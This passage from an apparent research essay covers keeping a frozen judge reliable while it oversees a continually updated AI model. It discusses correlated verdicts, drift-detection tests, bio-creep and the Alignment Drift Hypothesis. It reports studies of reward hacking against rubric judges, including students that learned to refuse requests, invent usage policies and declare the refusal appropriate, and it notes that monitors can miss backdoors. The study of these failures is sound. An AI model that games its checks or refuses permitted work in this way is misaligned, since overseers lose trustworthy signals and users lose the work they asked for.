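In their clearest experiment on dependence, they made the last four verdicts copy the first on some items. The gain from voting fell from 11.0 points with no copying to 8.6 when a quarter of the items had copied verdicts, 6.0 with half, 3.0 with three quarters and zero with all. Over the same range, the share of items on which at least four verdicts agreed rose from 47% to 100%. An evaluator who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have become more confident as the majority verdict became less accurate.

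Hu and colleagues also compared five kinds of dependence, all with a 35% error rate:

| Dependence between verdicts | Strength setting | Gain from five verdicts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +11.0 |
| Errors cluster on certain items | 0.25 | +8.2 |
| A shared prompt causes errors | 0.50 | +5.1 |
| Error patterns drift over time | 0.75 | +2.3 |
| An adversary aligns the errors | 0.90 | −1.3 |

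The strength of the dependence increases from row to row as its kind changes, so this comparison cannot rank the kinds by harm or show whether the kind matters separately from the strength. The accuracies behind the first four rows are identical, to four decimal places, to those in another of the paper's tables, where only the strength of a common cause varies.

In the same paper's tests with real verifiers, five calls to the same verifier gave a balanced accuracy of 72.2%, barely better than the 71.9% from one call. Five verifiers whose errors overlapped little reached 80.2%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that the benefit of extra verdicts also depends on the tasks. It took the majority verdict from nine calls, each to a judge picked at random from eight language models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this lowered the precision ceiling, a limit on the share of accepted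 answers that are correct, for 61% of problems. On another set of tasks, it raised the ceiling for 86% of tasks, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%.

### False alarms and a limited budget

A supervisor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each daily check has a 97% chance of raising at least one in a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵), and will raise between three and four on average. If the student drifts once a year, most alarms will be false even if the supervisor catches every drift, and the people who respond to them may stop taking them seriously. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, the evaluator would have to lower the rate to about 0.014% per check. This would mean raising the alarm threshold from about 2.3 standard errors to 3.6, so the supervisor would miss more of the smaller drifts.

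*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows that repeated testing can produce frequent false alarms. Li considers the risk that a judge available only through an API, an interface to a model that someone else runs, may change without notice. To detect such changes, Li has the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already rated, and tests for changes in the gap between its scores and theirs. Li describes the usual industry practice as running a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on the latest scores each time a new one arrives. On two datasets, this practice raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed. Li tests the judge, but repeated tests of a student create the same statistical problem. Because a rented judge may change, a developer who uses one should also verify that it is frozen.

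If the total number of questions is fixed, checking more often also leaves fewer questions for each check, so each check can detect only larger drifts. An intermediate interval can therefore be best. Suppose an evaluator can ask 100 questions a day and can save unused questions for later checks. The judge normally flags 5% of answers, and after a drift it flags 8%. For each schedule, the evaluator sets the threshold so that false alarms occur once a year on average. A normal approximation gives the following results.

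| Checking interval | Questions per check | Chance of catching the drift at each check | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 13% | 7 days |
| 7 days | 700 | 90% | 4 days |
| 30 days | 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 15 days |

Daily checks are slower than weekly ones here because each has so few questions. For a much larger drift, daily checks would be faster.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to judge new outputs or judge the same ones again. Hu and colleagues compared the two with a budget of about 5,120 calls. One verdict on each of 5,120 items gave a balanced accuracy of 60.5%, while five verdicts on each of 1,024 items gave 63.8%. A method that chose how many verdicts to collect for each item did best, at 65.4% on 1,497 items. These scores don't account for the thousands of items left unchecked when calls are used for repeated verdicts.

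That omission matters when the aim is to find faults. Suppose 2% of outputs are faulty and the judge catches 70% of faults at each attempt. With 5,000 calls, it can examine 5,000 outputs once each and catch about 70 of the 100 faults among them. If it instead examines 1,000 outputs five times each, it can catch at most the 20 or so faults they contain. For the same reason, repeated verdicts are a poor way to measure how often a student misbehaves, unless new outputs are hard to produce.

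### Pooling evidence from successive checks

A reading just below the alarm threshold is weak evidence of drift, but an evaluator who considers each check separately discards it. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of this evidence across checks. It is a standard method in quickest change detection, the study of how to notice a change soon after it happens without raising too many false alarms.

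The evaluator first specifies how the readings would be distributed with and without drift. The evidence Zᵢ from check i is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that check's results if the student has drifted divided by their probability if it has not. As *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets out the procedure, the running total S starts at zero and changes as follows:

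Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

The test raises the alarm when S reaches a threshold h. In the daily-questions example, a flagged answer adds ln(0.08/0.05), or 0.47, to S, and an accepted answer subtracts 0.032. A normal day with 5 flags in 100 answers lowers S by 0.70, and a day with 8 flags raises it by 0.81. A single day with 8 flags would attract no attention, but a run of them soon pushes S over the threshold.

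The total never falls below zero. Otherwise, a long period without drift would build up a large negative total. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains that evidence of a later change would first have to cancel this negative total.

A higher threshold, h, slows detection a little but makes false alarms much rarer. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) cites a result by the statistician Gary Lorden that the average time between false alarms grows at least roughly as eʰ, while the delay grows only in proportion to h. With daily checks, a threshold of 5.9 keeps false alarms at least a year apart on average and gives a delay of about 5.9 ÷ 0.81, or 7 days. Raising the threshold to 8.2 increases the average gap to at least ten years and adds only about 3 days to the delay.

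Lorden's bound is conservative. By a standard approximation, a threshold of about 4.3 would already give one false alarm a year, with a delay of about 5 days, close to that of the weekly checks in the table. If larger drift led the judge to flag 15% of answers, the cumulative-sum test would detect it in about a day, whereas weekly checks take at least 3.5 days on average. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) reviews the stronger result that, for independent observations, no method with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than the cumulative-sum test.

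The evaluator still has to choose what size of drift to look for. If the judge flags 6% of answers after the drift, a test set up for 8% loses 0.20 a day from its score on average and treats the change as normal. If the drift lies in a blind spot and the share of flags stays at 5%, repeated checks give the test no evidence to pool. *Trivium* (2026) likewise relies on the test only for changes that shift the monitored measurement by some minimum amount. Dependence between checks is a problem here too, because if the judge makes the same mistakes on the same questions every day, the test will count the same evidence many times.

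Cumulative-sum tests have had mixed results on language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed one on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The test caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. In an earlier part of the study, performance declined from the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline.

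Li tried the Page–Hinkley test, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes as mathematically equivalent to a cumulative sum. After calibration, the test raised false alarms in only 8% and 3% of unchanged runs on the two datasets. But when Li replaced the judge with a newer, slightly more lenient model, the test detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs. A test based on betting detected it in 97% and 83%, with false alarms in about 3%.

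*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to compare a changed model with its original version. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets, batch by batch, that the two models' scores will differ. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The test raises the alarm at 20, so the 5% limit on false alarms holds however often the evaluator checks. A cumulative-sum test, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. But the gambler's stake does not reset, so losses before a drift begins can delay its detection.

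Richter and colleagues scored the models' outputs with a fixed toxicity classifier, which makes their test a simple frozen supervisor. They removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 outputs. False alarms stayed below 5% for all three models. Llama 3 also became more toxic after ordinary training on unrelated tasks, and at strict settings the test detected this in all five versions tried.

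Given enough data, a test that looks for any difference will flag even harmless changes in a student that is supposed to learn. Richter and colleagues therefore let the evaluator set a tolerance, such as the difference produced by changing only the original model's sampling settings, which control how random its answers are. The tolerance applies to the size of the change in scores, so someone still has to decide whether a change that exceeds it is harmful.

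Pooling can also hide drift by mixing affected data with unaffected data. In one of Li's simulations, quality fell on only one topic and by one criterion. Tests that pooled all topics for each criterion never detected the drop, at any of three budgets, while separate tests for each topic did. But the more finely an evaluator divides the data, the higher the threshold each test needs to keep false alarms under control. Both approaches can miss very narrow changes. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only in response to particular inputs. If no prompt contains the trigger, further batches add no evidence of the backdoor.

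## How small errors add up under a fixed check

Richter and colleagues compare a changed model with its original version. An evaluator could instead compare each version with the one before it, which seems natural when a student updates several times a day and someone has to decide whether to keep the latest update. If the student gets worse slowly, whether anyone notices can depend on which earlier version the evaluator uses for comparison.

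### Which version to compare with

In a hypothetical example, each update lowers the student's safety score by half a point, and a check can reliably detect only drops of three points or more. If the check compares each version with the previous one, every drop is too small to act on, even after 100 updates have lowered the score by 50 points. Comparing each version with the original reveals the decline after about six updates, when the total loss reaches three points.

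Random error makes this contrast slightly less sharp. By Kaplan's definition, the smallest detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors, so a half-point drop is about 0.47 standard errors. With the usual threshold, comparison with the previous version would show a drop after about 7% of updates, against 2.5% if nothing had changed. Over 100 updates, that is about seven alarms instead of two or three, and each would probably disappear if someone repeated the check. Comparison with the original has an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the sixth update and a more than 99% chance at the tenth.

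An evaluator who keeps the readings can recover the long-run decline from the small steps. If r₀ is the original's reading and rₙ is the reading after n updates, then:

(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀

This works only if the evaluator measures each version once and reuses the result. If it measures both versions again for every comparison, the random errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The standard error of the total then grows with the square root of n, and the decline in the example becomes detectable after about 36 updates rather than six.

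Comparing with the original can also fail when the student first improves and then declines, because a version far worse than last month's may still be better than the one the developer first approved.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug regulators faced both problems before AI developers did. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If regulators compare each new drug with the last one they approved, successive drugs can gradually get worse even though each one passed its trial. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

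In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a protocol agreed in advance, without a new review each time. The researchers simulated several automatic protocols and measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update counted as acceptable if neither figure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

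| Policy | What an update must be acceptable against | Final sensitivity after slow decline | Final sensitivity after rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing, every update passes | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

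In the slow-decline simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Each update is acceptable on its own, but two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points. Under Reset, the software was updated about nine times and lost around 7 points on both measures. Under Baseline, it was usually updated only once and lost about a point.

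The other simulation reversed the ranking. The proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds. By then the software was so far ahead of the original that Baseline approved nearly any update. It approved 42 on average, and its average performance over the run was hardly better than if it had approved them all. Reset did best because it compared each proposal with a version that was already good.

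Only the policies that looked further back did well in both. BAC, short for bad approval count, requires an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. It also gives the tests a shared error budget, so the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds stays below 0.2. Each new test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. Without such a limit, a manufacturer who kept submitting bad updates would eventually get one through by luck. However, BAC slows progress. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under BAC, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% with no test.

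BAC broke down when the versions' relative merits kept changing. In one simulation, the proposed versions were worse on average but looked better at certain times, and the software ended at 63.3% sensitivity, compared with 77.3% for the untouched original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, states more generally that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A student whose users bring it new kinds of work each month does not meet that condition. Feng and colleagues also doubted that any automatic policy could control errors indefinitely while still approving good updates quickly, and suggested a full expert review every couple of years.

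For a learning student, these results favour keeping the original and the best later versions as baselines. Saved checkpoints take little storage, but running them all on current tasks takes substantial compute. The simulated tests used the true diagnoses, so chance was their only source of error. A frozen judge also has blind spots, and it will miss a decline that falls in one of them, even if it compares the student with every earlier version.

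### Errors that compound within a task

Small errors also add up during a single long task, where one mistake can put a student in a situation that it handles badly and so lead to the next. The theory of this comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies the actions of an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Over a task of T steps, its extra cost compared with the expert can be as high as:

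T²ε

The number of mistakes can grow roughly with the square of the task's length because the learner trained only on situations the expert encountered. Similarly, a learner driver who has watched only perfect driving has never seen how to steer back onto the road. In the worst case, once the learner leaves the expert's path, it gets every later step wrong. With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, it then makes about 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately each time. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the worst-case average to about 19, nearly four times as many.

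Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on all the examples collected so far and tries again. With enough rounds and data, the extra cost of the best version is at most about:

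u·T·ε

Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most loss one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the added loss grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

The quadratic growth is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from demonstrations alone can also achieve linear growth if the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and training measures error with the logarithmic loss. Under those conditions, asking the expert for corrections doesn't guarantee any improvement without further assumptions. In practice, corrections still seem to help language models that use tools over many steps. *Imitation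 Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has the student begin each task and the expert take over partway through to finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes steps by a teacher and a student, and found consistent gains over three other training methods on software-engineering tasks, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The main lesson for supervision is that a supervisor should examine situations the current student reaches by its own actions. A fixed set of test questions, or a record of situations the original model met, may miss faults that appear only twenty steps into a job, after the student has made a small error and begun to cover for it. Fixed questions are still useful because results from different months are hard to compare if the questions change. An evaluator could get some of both advantages by having the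 original and the current student each continue from the same points in the current student's recent work.

The analogy with imitation learning is limited because drift across updates changes the student itself and persists unless someone intervenes, whereas a mistake in imitation learning changes the learner's surroundings, which reset when the task ends. No theorem here implies that drift grows with the square of the number of updates. If every update does equal damage, the student's shortfall grows linearly, although the total harm it has done along the way grows roughly with the square. DAgger also relies on an expert whose advice is right in every situation the learner reaches. A frozen supervisor may be least reliable in the unfamiliar ones, and if it only measures the student, it does not correct the student's errors.

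### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that if people make a long series of small changes to an AI system, and select the changes with fixed and unreliable measures of alignment, the system will end up misaligned in ways those measures miss. The three illustrate it with two toy models, one of selection in a population of 10,000 agents and one in which gradients adjust four parameters. Simpler examples of selection and gradient updates, with invented numbers, are enough to show the conditions the hypothesis requires.

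Suppose a developer selects among many variants of an agent by keeping the half that score best on a fixed test, then copies them with small random changes. If scores and true alignment follow a joint normal distribution, keeping the top half raises average alignment by about 0.8r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose the random changes then lower average alignment by 0.1 standard deviations, because a good disposition is easier to damage than to improve. Alignment rises if r is above 0.125 and falls if r is below it. Even a weak test, with a correlation of 0.3, would therefore raise average alignment by 0.14 standard deviations a round, so unreliable measurement alone doesn't produce misalignment.

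The danger is that r may fall, because selection removes the faults that the test can detect and leaves agents that increasingly differ in ways it cannot. Scores remain high throughout, but if r falls to 0.05, average alignment drops by 0.06 standard deviations a round, or 3 over 50 rounds if the spread of alignment stays the same.

Gradient training moves each parameter in the direction that improves the score, instead of selecting among random variants. Suppose an agent has four parameters, all at zero when it is perfectly aligned, and an alignment test depends on only two of them. As a side effect of learning new tasks, all four rise by 0.01 at every update. Training on the alignment test also pulls the two measured parameters a tenth of the way back to zero each time, so they settle at 0.1. Nothing pulls the other two back, and they reach 4 after 400 updates, but the test score is almost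 the same then as at the 50th update.

Without the push, the unmeasured parameters would have stayed at zero, because a gradient doesn't move a parameter that has no effect on the score. So under gradient training, the hypothesis requires pressure toward misalignment as well as a gap in the tests. Such pressure is plausible, for example in a job that rewards overbilling, but someone has to argue for it in each case.

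A counting argument is meant to show that harmful drift is likely without identifying a specific source for it. Many more misaligned than aligned versions of a model may pass a fixed set of tests, since a model can have the wrong goals in many different ways. If so, a model that drifts among these versions will spend most of its time misaligned. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of turning an aligned model into a misaligned one that still passes, and a 0.1% chance of doing the reverse. A model that starts aligned has a 39% chance of being aligned after 100 updates, and in the long run the chance settles at 9%.

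The argument's weak point is its assumption that training wanders at random among the versions that pass. Training starts from one particular model and usually makes small changes, so it may be unable to reach most of the misaligned versions, and the 1% in the example may really be one in a million. A well-aligned model might also help to preserve its alignment, for instance by reporting training data that would corrupt it. People rarely keep their tests unchanged for hundreds of updates, whereas the hypothesis assumes that the measures stay fixed. Clymer and colleagues themselves think the hypothesis is probably false of current agents.

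The hypothesis is therefore a warning about a particular setup, in which the model is updated many times, real pressure pushes it in a bad direction, and the check never improves. Pairing a frozen supervisor with a continually learning student meets the first and third conditions.

### When the student trains against the check

Researchers have measured something close to this drift in models that train directly on a fixed supervisor's scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then trained a student to score well on a proxy. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose and then fell as the student moved further from its starting point. This decline in real quality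 while the proxy score still rises is called overoptimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that fits the earlier experiments:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's distribution of answers has moved from the original's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start. In the paper, the same curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

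More recent experiments use language-model judges, which are closer to the supervisors discussed here. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. A cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked each answer against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria for that question. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded Qwen3-8B on a separate medical benchmark. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

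The direction of the curves matters more here than the gap between them, because a constant bias in either judge cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the student changed. They examined which criteria the weaker judge wrongly credited and how the student's answers had changed. Both suggested that the curves diverged because of template-like shortcuts in the answers rather than a fault in the stronger judge.

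Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the apparent progress was false. At each checkpoint, they calculated what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, so a better judge greatly slowed the damage in these runs.

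But the stronger judge did not give the student the right target. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that judges who graded the answers as a whole, without the rubric, preferred the original model to the one trained under the stronger judge on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to what the rubrics left out. After training, the answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

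Students do not exploit every weakness in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for planting known biases in a judge and tracking their effect on training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that students exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. A student has to stumble on a weakness before training can reinforce it, so a flaw in the judge may be harmless for hundreds of steps before the student starts to exploit it.

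A supervisor that only approves updates is under less pressure than these judges because it doesn't direct what the student writes. But only the updates it approves survive, so the selection process described in the Alignment Drift Hypothesis still happens, more slowly.

### Renewing the supervisor

If a fixed check wears out in this way, it could be replaced from time to time, but it is hard to find a good source for the replacement. A supervisor that never changes will eventually lack concepts that the student has, as with the person in the box. A supervisor rebuilt from the latest student will have those concepts, but it may also excuse whatever the student has learned to excuse. Repeatedly rebuilding the supervisor from the student resembles the Reset policy in medical software, because each new supervisor is only slightly more lenient than the last and no single replacement looks like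 a mistake.

When developers find a problem, they can roll the student back to an earlier checkpoint instead of choosing a new supervisor. This is certain to remove the drift if they go back far enough, which requires knowing roughly when it began. The longer the drift goes undetected, the more useful learning the rollback also erases. If the same supervisor then oversees the same kind of learning, the student may well drift the same way again.

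Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested renewal and rollback together. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and the student and its reward models were far smaller. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the student's latest answers, the researchers trained a new reward model on those comparisons, and the student trained against it. The new reward models were harder to exploit than the first because they were trained on the kind of answers the student now gave. Training each one on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

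The outcome also depended on how the student began each round. Resetting it to its starting point was the most reliable method. When it instead continued from where it had stopped, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, despite training against a better reward model. Starting each round from a blend of old and new weights led to steady improvement on average but did not rescue the runs that had gone badly wrong. The advantage of resetting is discouraging for continual learning, because resetting discards everything the student learned in the round. These results suggest that renewing the supervisor works much better before serious drift than after it.

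The new labels in this experiment came from the gold model, which the student's training did not affect. Renewal is worth doing because of that independence. If the student or a close copy had supplied the labels, the new reward model would have learned to rate the student's answers as the student itself does. Independent labels have to come from people, running code, looking things up, or models with a different history, and they cost more than labels from the latest checkpoint. *Consent-Based RL* suggests retraining the judge to predict its environment, which also attempts to add new knowledge without the student's habits. Whatever the source, a developer can borrow a rule from Feng and colleagues and test each new supervisor against all the earlier ones, not only the one it replaces, on cases with known answers.

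Yang and colleagues tried a less demanding kind of renewal that keeps the same judge and rubric. At every training step, they dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, so that no single shortcut would raise it every time. Late in training, the stronger judge scored the 8-billion-parameter model 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science with the 50% setting than without the change. The science score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. In these runs, making a fixed check less predictable slowed its exploitation but did not prevent it.

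A developer can also keep one check out of training and use it only for monitoring. This is how Yang and colleagues found the decline after step 240 in their experiment, and how Mahmoud and colleagues found the growing share of false credit in theirs. The check doesn't have to be a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated how differently the student behaved with and without the rubric, using only the probabilities the student assigned to its own answers. In all four of their runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end and so gave no warning.

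A held-out check loses some of its value each time someone acts on it. A developer who stops training when the second judge's score falls, or ships the version it scores highest, is also selecting for high scores from that judge, only more slowly. The check loses less value if it is used to trigger an investigation and ground truth is used to decide whether there is a problem.

A check kept out of training can still share the weaknesses of the check used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge failed about seven times as often as their strong one, but that the types of failure, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a criterion, occurred in nearly the same proportions in both. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more alarming case, in which students were trained against small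 judges that had learned from a larger gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When the small judges gave a score straight away, the gold judge's score fell as the training score rose, which is the usual pattern. When they reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's score rose as well, which looked like success.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the students had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. These answers fooled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, used them to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The small judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, so they could be expected to share some of its weaknesses, but GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training. A person would have noticed the trick after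 reading a handful of the answers.

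## Experiments on whether models make the same mistakes

GPT-4.1's failure to spot the invented refusals suggests that two systems can share a weakness without contact. Decades before there were language models to test, researchers measured how often this happens in ordinary software.

### Programs written by separate people

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the 27-program experiment mentioned earlier. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote the programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. In a million further tests, six programs never failed, and the average failure rate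 was about 0.07%.

If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Writing the programs at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed every one of the same tests, compared with less than one joint failure expected by chance.

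About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong in borderline cases once a computer rounds the numbers. Other programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but caused wrong results for the same inputs. So a judge can miss a student's faults without having the same flaw, if it goes wrong on the same cases.

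The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of writing several versions of a program, and some of his former students blamed it on casual programming and inadequate testing. In their own study of six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that independence depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, which counting identical faults cannot establish. They could find no published test of this in the UCLA study. They added that an experiment led by NASA had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. That experiment used 20 programs from four universities, and its researchers included one of the critics.

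This is one side's account of a bitter argument, but Knight and Leveson limit their claim to a single programming problem and do not conclude that extra versions are useless. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

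In the UCLA study, further testing after the researchers had accepted the programs uncovered five more faults, two of which were identical. Five faults are very few, but they offer a hint that shared mistakes may survive checking. This is plausible because the people who design the tests may also miss a mistake that comes naturally to several programmers.

### How alike language models' errors are

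Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in the multi-version method by making extra versions easy to produce. Whether those versions differ in useful ways depends on how similar the models' errors are. Raw agreement is a poor measure of that similarity, since two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right.

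Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA. For multiple-choice questions with m options, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that two models give to the right answer. Unrelated models with these accuracies would pick the same option with probability:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (m − 1)

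The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers choosing the same wrong answer by chance. If c_obs is the actual probability of agreement, the similarity of the two models is:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

As an invented example, suppose two models pick the same option on 80% of ten-option questions. If both are right 80% of the time, chance would produce 64% agreement, and κ is 0.44. If both are right only half the time, chance would produce 28% agreement, and κ is 0.72. κ is higher in the second case because models that are right only half the time must share many errors to agree on 80% of questions.

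A κ of zero means that two models agree no more often than unrelated models would. That baseline treats all questions as equally hard, so κ also rises when both models find the same questions difficult, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. A supervisor misses the fault whether it shares a specific weakness with the other model or the fault is hard for every model, but replacing the supervisor is less likely to help in the second case.

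Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, two collections of difficult questions. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. Switching to a different architecture may not be enough to avoid the trend. The models date from early 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than today's.

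*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with results for 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked at random among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Rates above random are easy to reach because some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone, including people. Still, the results show that a second model's agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

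Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on wrong answers, holding the other measured features constant. The last row of the table adds their estimates for each model's accuracy and for the combination of the two.

| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
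| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

A judge from another company may therefore share many of the student's errors, especially if both models are very capable. Models from different companies may also have a common origin. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

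Different knowledge is also valuable when the supervisor provides the training signal. Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger student learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. They tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and trained each supervisor on the task first. The students began at 75.1% accuracy on average, 4.1 points below their supervisors. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points, which put them ahead of their supervisors.

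Students gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. Some of the gain seems to have come from knowledge that only the supervisor had. Goel and colleagues found that students that learned from the supervisor correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the supervisor got right but that students trained on the true answers got wrong. An earlier checkpoint has little knowledge that its student lacks, except what the student has forgotten, so the student may gain less from it than from an equally good model that was trained differently.

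### Shared error and favouritism

A judge can overrate a similar model because it would make the same mistakes, or because it prefers text that resembles its own. Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of shared mistakes by using each judge's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key, so writing style could not affect the scores. The judges still overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had chosen it too.

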